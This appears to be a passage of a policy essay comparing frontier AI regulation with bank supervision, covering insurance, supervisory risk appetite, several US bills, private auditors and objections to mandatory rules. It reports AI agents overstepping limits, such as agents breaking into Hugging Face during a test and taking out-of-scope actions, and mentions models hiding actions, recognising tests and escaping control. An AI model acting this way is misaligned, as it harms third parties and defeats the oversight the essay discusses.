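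Insurance can also make a company less careful, because the insurer pays for the damage. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. Some insurers have enforced safety codes and paid for safety research, while others have charged too little in order to win customers, or encouraged customers to comply superficially and hide information.

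Trout expects insurers to be most useful for catastrophes that harm people other than an AI company's customers. Customers punish a company whose product hurts them, but the market does less to protect everyone else, and executives tend to underestimate rare disasters. He recommends compulsory insurance for catastrophic AI risks only, which should encourage the leading developers to share one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual (owned by its policyholders). He would also bar pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they cover.

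A mutual insurer would give each developer a financial stake in its competitors' safety, much as fear of a shared shutdown gave nuclear operators a stake in each other's. A single insurer would also have no rival to undercut by inspecting less. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and so has a professional interest in the subject, though he states that it didn't fund the research.

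An insurer would have no history of AI catastrophes to calculate a premium from, and probably no one would sell $200 billion of cover. Money also can't undo the worst harms. Insurance could pay to rebuild a hospital's computer systems but couldn't stop a pandemic. A bank's capital can repay its creditors in full, and a central bank can lend to other banks during a panic, but Mehta notes that AI has no equivalent of this emergency lending. Insurance would therefore be useful mainly for giving developers a reason to prevent accidents, and couldn't replace a supervisor with the power to delay a dangerous model.

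### Where the comparison with banks holds

Supervision is practical because there are so few companies. Assigning 20 supervisors to each of six developers would take 120 people, about as many as the EU's AI Office employs in total. Assuming each supervisor costs $500,000 a year, the total would be $60 million a year, which the developers could easily pay through fees, as national banks do to fund the OCC.

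The basic problem is also similar. A failed bank can harm people who never dealt with it, and so can an AI agent that breaks into another company. In both industries, firms know far more about their risks than outsiders do and have reasons to withhold some of that knowledge.

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) similarly assume that a developer's interests differ from the public's, but that developers are best placed to invent safety practices while the risks are changing and poorly understood. They recommend starting mostly with broad legal principles, such as a duty to develop AI safely. Regulators and third parties would closely check how companies comply, governments would urgently build expertise, and the law would probably become more detailed over time.

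For the AI agent in the example, a broad principle would require the developer to keep out-of-scope actions rare, while a detailed rule would prescribe the 10,000 tasks and the limit of one in 1,000. The rule would be easier to enforce, but developers might train their agents to pass the test, which could also soon be out of date. Under the principle, the developer would propose the test and limit, and the supervisor would decide whether they were good enough, which is much how bank supervisors treat risk appetite.

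California's law lets developers choose their methods, as Schuett and colleagues advise, but lacks the close oversight their approach depends on. If nobody checks compliance with a broad principle, a company has to do little more than it would under a voluntary framework.

Schuett and colleagues' argument also depends on regulators with limited expertise being better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. This seems plausible but uncertain. A supervisor can ask why a company ran 3,000 tests instead of 10,000 without knowing how to design the agent, but she would find it much harder to tell whether the agent had recognised that it was being tested. Schuett and colleagues accept that more detailed rules might be better if their assumptions are wrong.

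### Speed, expertise and foreign competitors

Large banks change slowly enough for yearly examinations, but Mehta measures AI's cycles in weeks to quarters. The ECB gave banks almost four months to submit plans for handling AI-driven attacks, and an AI developer might have trained and released a new model in that time. Examiners based at the company would help, because they could see a problem during training. But they would also need authority to act quickly, without the long reviews that preceded the orders against banks.

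Governments would struggle to hire supervisors because the few people who can judge a frontier model can earn far more by building one. The higher pay would also tempt supervisors to please companies that might later hire them. Wills suggests that governments compete by offering real decision-making power. That would attract some people, but probably not to an agency that could only write reports.

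Foreign competitors are harder to supervise in AI than in banking. A foreign bank usually needs local permission to take deposits, so the host country can supervise its operations there. But anyone can download an open-weight model released in one country, and a supervisor elsewhere can do little about its developer. Mehta hopes that the US, the EU and a third major jurisdiction could agree on common AI standards like those the Basel Committee sets for banks.

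Foreign competition weakens the case for supervision more for some risks than for others. Someone who wants help building a weapon may turn to a foreign model. But a supervisor who stops a developer's agent from breaking into another company has prevented that break-in regardless of what anyone does abroad, and most of the incidents of 2026 were break-ins.

### How much failure would a supervisor accept?

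Even a good supervisor will miss things. *Acting under uncertainty* (Balan and Zamil, 2026), a paper published by the Bank for International Settlements, uses the term "supervisory risk" for the danger that an authority fails to find or fix a serious problem in time. The paper argues that no authority can eliminate this risk with limited staff and information, and that trying might do harm. Preventing every bank failure would probably also prevent a lot of useful lending.

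Supervisors always tolerate some failure, usually without saying how much. Different teams may then treat similar banks differently, and their standards can drift. Balan and Zamil recommend that supervisors write a risk appetite statement for themselves, with indicators and an independent unit to check how teams apply it. They found very few authorities with anything like this, mainly Canada's bank supervisor and the ECB, where Balan works. Under the ECB's version, examiners needn't examine every risk in equal depth each year.

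An AI supervisor would find it harder than a bank supervisor to decide how much risk to tolerate. Most bank failures do only financial harm, and deposit insurance protects ordinary customers, so a government can accept an occasional failure. It could take a similar view of an AI agent that sometimes opens the wrong file. It could hardly accept an occasional pandemic caused by AI, but no developer could prove that the chance of one was zero, so a supervisor who required that proof would have to ban every new model.

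She would instead have to decide which harms justify delaying a launch on weak evidence and which to leave to the company. A written risk tolerance would let legislators and developers challenge those decisions before an accident, if the agency kept using it. The OCC adopted a statement of its own risk appetite in 2016, but senior officials told Balan and Zamil that it no longer guides how the agency is run.

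## What would the proposed rules make AI developers do differently?

A supervisor needs legal authority to stop a developer from taking a risk, and by early December 2026 Congress had passed no law giving anyone that authority over frontier AI. Several bills would grant it, to very different degrees.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November, and a discussion draft followed in early December. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the same week. The third bill is Representative Lori Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act, which she and the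 Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July. Obernolte has not formally joined the revision.

The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, is narrower and would give emergency powers to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Anthropic has also shown lawmakers its own draft, which Politico revealed in October. Kyler (2026) lists other proposals in *Reining in AI is a world-wide effort*, including one from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to permanently ban superintelligent AI.

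The table is based on Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE sponsors' summary, and news reports on the other texts. A dash marks a point these sources don't cover.

| | SAFE | MONITOR | FRONTIER | Kill Switch | Anthropic's draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who examines | Government evaluators inside the company | Independent verification organisations | Private organisations with a government licence | — | Outside evaluators on a Commerce register |
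| Approval before release | Models must meet government standards | Yes | No general approval | — | No |
| Who sets the acceptable risk | The government | The regulator, through its approvals | Mostly the developer | DHS, when it decides whether to issue an order | Mostly the developer |
| Reports | Safety frameworks and incidents | — | Model information, risk plans and incidents | Incidents within 15 days | Safety plans, model reports and major incidents |
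| Who can halt a model | Commerce secretary | Commerce | Commerce secretary | DHS | A federal judge, at Commerce's request |
| Penalties | Civil penalties, and liability to third parties | — | Civil or criminal, in the July version | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order | — |
| Start | Emergency power almost at once, most duties after 18 months | — | — | DHS rules due within 90 days | — |
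| State law | Stronger state laws stand | Stronger state laws stand | Stronger state laws stand in the revision | — | Overrides some state laws |

### From resident examiners to disclosure

SAFE comes closest to bank supervision. Government evaluators would work inside each company, as resident examiners do at the largest banks, and test models before internal use or release. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) adds civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority" to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger.

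MONITOR would give the government a firmer veto, but mainly at release, which makes it more like drug approval than ongoing bank supervision. FRONTIER is closer to an annual audit of a company's accounts, with emergency powers added. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the July version would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's development only in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Kill Switch Act consists almost entirely of emergency powers and leaves everyday risk management to the companies.

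Anthropic's draft relies most heavily on disclosure, but developers would also have to test their models and let registered evaluators review their published safety plans. The government would find it hard to stop a model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. It would need to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

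Anthropic has a particular reason to want a judge involved. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that export controls kept two of the company's models unavailable from 12 June to 1 July. In CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than FRONTIER.

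Six weeks after the draft became public, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for much more than it contained. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) says his proposals include compulsory risk assessments before training, embedded evaluators and government power to block unsafe models. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* adds that Amodei considers these a minimum and opposes broad preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. The October draft would override some state laws, so it is no longer a reliable guide to what Anthropic would accept.

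### Documents and incident reports

A federal law requiring developers to publish safety plans would almost certainly get them to do so, but it would change little at the leading companies because California already requires such plans. When OpenAI and Anthropic wrote documents to comply with existing laws, they covered more kinds of risk but left their most demanding commitments in separate voluntary documents. They would probably do the same under a federal law that let them decide what the plans contain.

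Incident reporting could change more, depending on what counts as an incident. Lieu and Moran introduced the Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and only systems that a company offers to others. OpenAI would apparently not have had to report the attack that prompted the bill, because it began in a test of an unreleased model.

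The bill could also leave out a developer's newest and most capable model until well after its release. It applies to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and, if the operator offers them to others, earned at least $500 million in the previous year. A newly released model would have no revenue from the previous year, so it would not be covered unless DHS treated it as a version of an older system.

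A broader definition would very probably bring such events to an authority's attention. The EU's reporting duty seems to have done so in 2026, when California's narrower one did not. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate commerce committee, has proposed a broader reporting requirement than Lieu's test. According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, developers would have to report any loss of control over autonomous agents.

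Reporting deadlines also need careful reading. The June draft that led to FRONTIER gave companies 15 days to report a critical incident, or 24 hours if someone was in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Anthropic's draft gives evaluators 72 hours to report an imminent risk, but CNA explains that this period starts only when they complete their assessment. An evaluator who noticed the danger in the first week of a two-month review could apparently wait until the review ended to report it.

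### Examiners inside the company

Government evaluators who could see what a company's employees see would very likely learn things that AI developers don't now tell the authorities. The best evidence for this is that random inspections of Italian banks led the banks to admit bad loans they had been hiding. METR's work at Anthropic shows that outsiders can work inside an AI developer.

It is less certain that developers would then behave differently. When a borrower stops paying, a bank inspector can cite accounting rules on what must follow. An AI examiner who finds that a model sometimes hides its actions also needs a standard for how often is too often. Under SAFE, the government would set such standards. FRONTIER has no binding federal standards, so its auditors would often have to judge a company against the company's own plan.

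The most predictable effect of SAFE on daily work is that developers would have to test a new model earlier and wait for the results before letting their own staff use it. That still might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened before any deployment. SAFE's evaluators would therefore need to check both the test results and how a company isolates its tests.

### Approval and stop orders

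Compulsory approval would delay releases by at least the length of the review. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. If a regulator had reviewed them one at a time, for 30 days each, the reviews would have taken four months. Developers would probably respond by releasing fewer, larger updates, or by arguing that an update wasn't a new model. This prediction is based on their incentives, since no country has run such a system for frontier AI. The added delay might be smaller than this example suggests, because Hashim and colleagues see MONITOR as formalising what the Trump administration already does.

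Developers required to keep a working off switch would almost certainly do so for models that run on their own servers, but no law can make the switch work for a model that people have already downloaded.

The fine under the Kill Switch Act, at most $20 million, would be too small on its own to persuade a large developer to obey an order to use the switch. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day. If one model brought in half of that, switching it off would cost the company about $68 million a day in revenue. Few companies would openly defy DHS, though, since a court order and a public scandal would probably follow.

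The power to issue stop orders would probably have little effect on ordinary incidents. Baker Botts observes that none of the incidents disclosed so far caused damage on the scale in Anthropic's draft. The draft's test concerns future risk, so past damage isn't decisive, but Commerce would have had to convince a judge that the next break-in could soon cost $1 billion. FRONTIER's standard of "imminent catastrophic risk" is similarly hard to meet. Under either text, a developer whose agents kept breaking into small companies would have more to fear from bad publicity than from a stop order.

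### A limit on how fast AI improves AI

SAFE also addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, could make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing a model. It could also require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues believe this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

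This provision is the closest in any of the bills to a bank's risk limit, because the company would set the limit and an authority could enforce it. Developers would probably offer limits on inputs, which are easier to measure than capabilities. For example, a developer might promise that AI agents working without human approval would use no more than 20 percent of its research computing, and an examiner could check that against usage logs. A limit on capabilities would be much harder to check, as Anthropic discovered when it tried to define a doubling in the speed of progress. Companies would have a strong incentive to propose high limits, so the effect would depend on whether CAISI insisted on lower ones.

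Amodei's simpler version would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors. Anthropic now waits 14 days, so it would have to wait four to six times as long. A regulator could easily check whether a developer had waited, but the check wouldn't show whether the extra weeks had revealed any hidden dangers.

SAFE would also change incentives by making developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Hugging Face could presumably have claimed its losses from OpenAI. Developers would have a financial reason to isolate their tests better, at least against harms small enough for them to pay for. These predictions come from economic theory, not from observed changes at AI companies.

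### Eighteen months, and a veto

If SAFE became law in March 2027, most of its duties would begin in September 2028. Wiblin argues in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that limits on self-improving AI need to be in place within nine months. An earlier bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, would have given the Department of Energy 90 days to start compulsory testing. But an agency that began before it had hired competent testers would have to accept much of what developers told it. The EU's AI Office needed months just to get access to one model.

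A presidential veto is the larger obstacle. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 and 67 votes if everyone votes. Supporters would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. SAFE has one Republican sponsor so far. For the next two years, the bills may influence developers mainly as a warning of what could follow another serious incident.

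### Private auditors with a public licence

MONITOR, FRONTIER and Anthropic's draft would all leave examinations to private organisations that the government licenses or registers. Under the June version of FRONTIER, CAISI would have certified these organisations, and each large developer would have needed an audit every six months. This middle option may be the easiest to pass. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) quotes Representative Sam Liccardo, who sees support for outside auditing among both large developers and safety advocates.

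Few people can evaluate frontier AI systems, and private auditors can pay them more than a government agency can. Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that most researchers capable of this work are employed by the companies that build the systems. An agency that licensed private auditors would need only enough experts to check the auditors.

The company may choose and pay its own auditor, which creates a conflict of interest. Anthropic's draft allows developers to pay evaluators as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. A developer therefore can't pay more for a favorable report, but an evaluator paid $5 million for each of two reviews a year could still lose $10 million a year if a harsh report leads the developer to switch to a more lenient evaluator.

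A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much auditors' independence can matter. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random group of factories, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) instead had auditors assigned at random, paid them from a central pool and sent people to repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under the old system often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Those under the new system reported more honestly, and their factories then polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from changing how auditors were paid.

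Congress could copy the whole arrangement for AI. The Commerce Department could assign licensed auditors, pay them from a levy on developers and have CAISI repeat a sample of their tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators, for much the same reason. Repeating an AI test would be less conclusive than repeating a pollution reading, because two honest teams can get different results from the same model. Still, auditors would have a reason not to overlook obvious problems if they knew their tests might be repeated.

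An honest auditor can find that a company followed its plan even if the plan is weak, so better auditors would not fill the gap in standards. A coalition including ARI (2026), a group that campaigns for AI regulation, wrote to the Senate's leaders asking for both independent audits and binding government standards.

### The case for staying voluntary

The Trump administration wants to remove obstacles to innovation and win the AI race, particularly against China, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. It has opposed even fairly light rules. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the administration wrote to Utah's Senate to oppose a Republican's bill that mainly required safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection. Scholars at the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, have also argued for years that the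 law should punish actual harm instead of making companies seek permission first.

#### Rules could fix methods that are still immature

Nobody yet knows how to test a frontier model well, and a statute could oblige companies to keep running tests that are no longer informative. Anthropic gave up on specifying its tests in advance, which supports this worry. Thresholds also become outdated quickly. If the cost of training a model to a given level fell by two-thirds each year, a model that costs $300 million today would cost $100 million in a year, and the Kill Switch Act would no longer cover it.

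The best reply to the argument about immature methods is to write the authority, but not the tests, into the statute. SAFE does this by letting an agency set and revise standards. Bank supervision has worked this way for decades, although it gives officials a lot of discretion. The same argument also counts against freezing state law, as the July version of FRONTIER would have done. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia said of its predecessor's three-year freeze, in Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

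#### Rules could protect the companies that help to write them

Startup founder Brivael Le Pogam, quoted by Freedom Bunker, argues that rules only the largest laboratories can afford to follow would let those laboratories write the terms and shut others out. He also objects that Amodei discusses controlling AI at length without addressing how to control the officials who would have the power to shut it off.

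The thresholds address much of the first point. The framework behind Anthropic's draft, as Baker Botts describes it, covers only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. A startup with $20 million in revenue would have no duties under it, though a company growing towards the threshold would still have to prepare. Le Pogam is right that one of the regulated companies has written a bill. But the bills that followed were stricter than Anthropic's, which would be surprising if the company controlled the process.

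His point about officials is harder to dismiss, and it is a good reason for courts to review their orders. Having no AI statute doesn't provide that protection either, as the export controls on Anthropic's models showed.

#### Rules could slow American companies while China's continue

In a September post quoted by WLRN, President Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for rules that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". The concern about China is more substantial. Amodei himself says American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If a 90-day wait delayed the next model by 90 days, it could use up half of a six-month lead, and the loss could recur with each generation.

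Among American companies, though, a law could reduce the competitive disadvantage of being cautious. In MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, Schiff describes a collective action problem in which a company that slows down alone falls behind. Google made its four releases in the same autumn that Anthropic postponed its next training run. If every American developer had to wait, none would lose ground to the others by waiting.

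That reply doesn't address competition from Chinese developers, and the banking evidence doesn't help much. Banks under closer supervision didn't grow more slowly than similar banks, but their main competitors were under American supervision too. A long compulsory wait therefore requires either a comfortable lead over Chinese developers or an agreement with China. Inspections and incident reports take far less time, so the same objection applies much less to them.

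#### Effort could move from safety to compliance

Bank directors on risk committees estimated that half their meeting time went to regulatory matters. An AI developer has few people who understand its most dangerous models, and filling in forms takes them away from those models. Differences between state laws add to the burden. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology industry association, gave Keith the example of laws that require companies to check users' ages but restrict the data they can use to do it. Maui Now's *Schatz, colleagues introduce legislation to repeal Trump’s AI Moratorium* (2026) reports that the White House warned in March of a "patchwork of conflicting state laws".

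The new bills wouldn't end the patchwork of state laws, because they let stronger ones stand. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center suggests that federal law match the best state protections, which would leave states less reason to add their own. Companies would still face some duplication.

How much effort compliance wastes also depends on what the law requires. Mandated committees had no measurable effect on bank risk, but inspectors who read loan files changed what banks did. Writing a plan for a regulator who never visits takes up the safety team's time without uncovering any problems. An examiner who reads the logs of a model's behaviour also takes up some of the team's time, but may find a problem they have missed.
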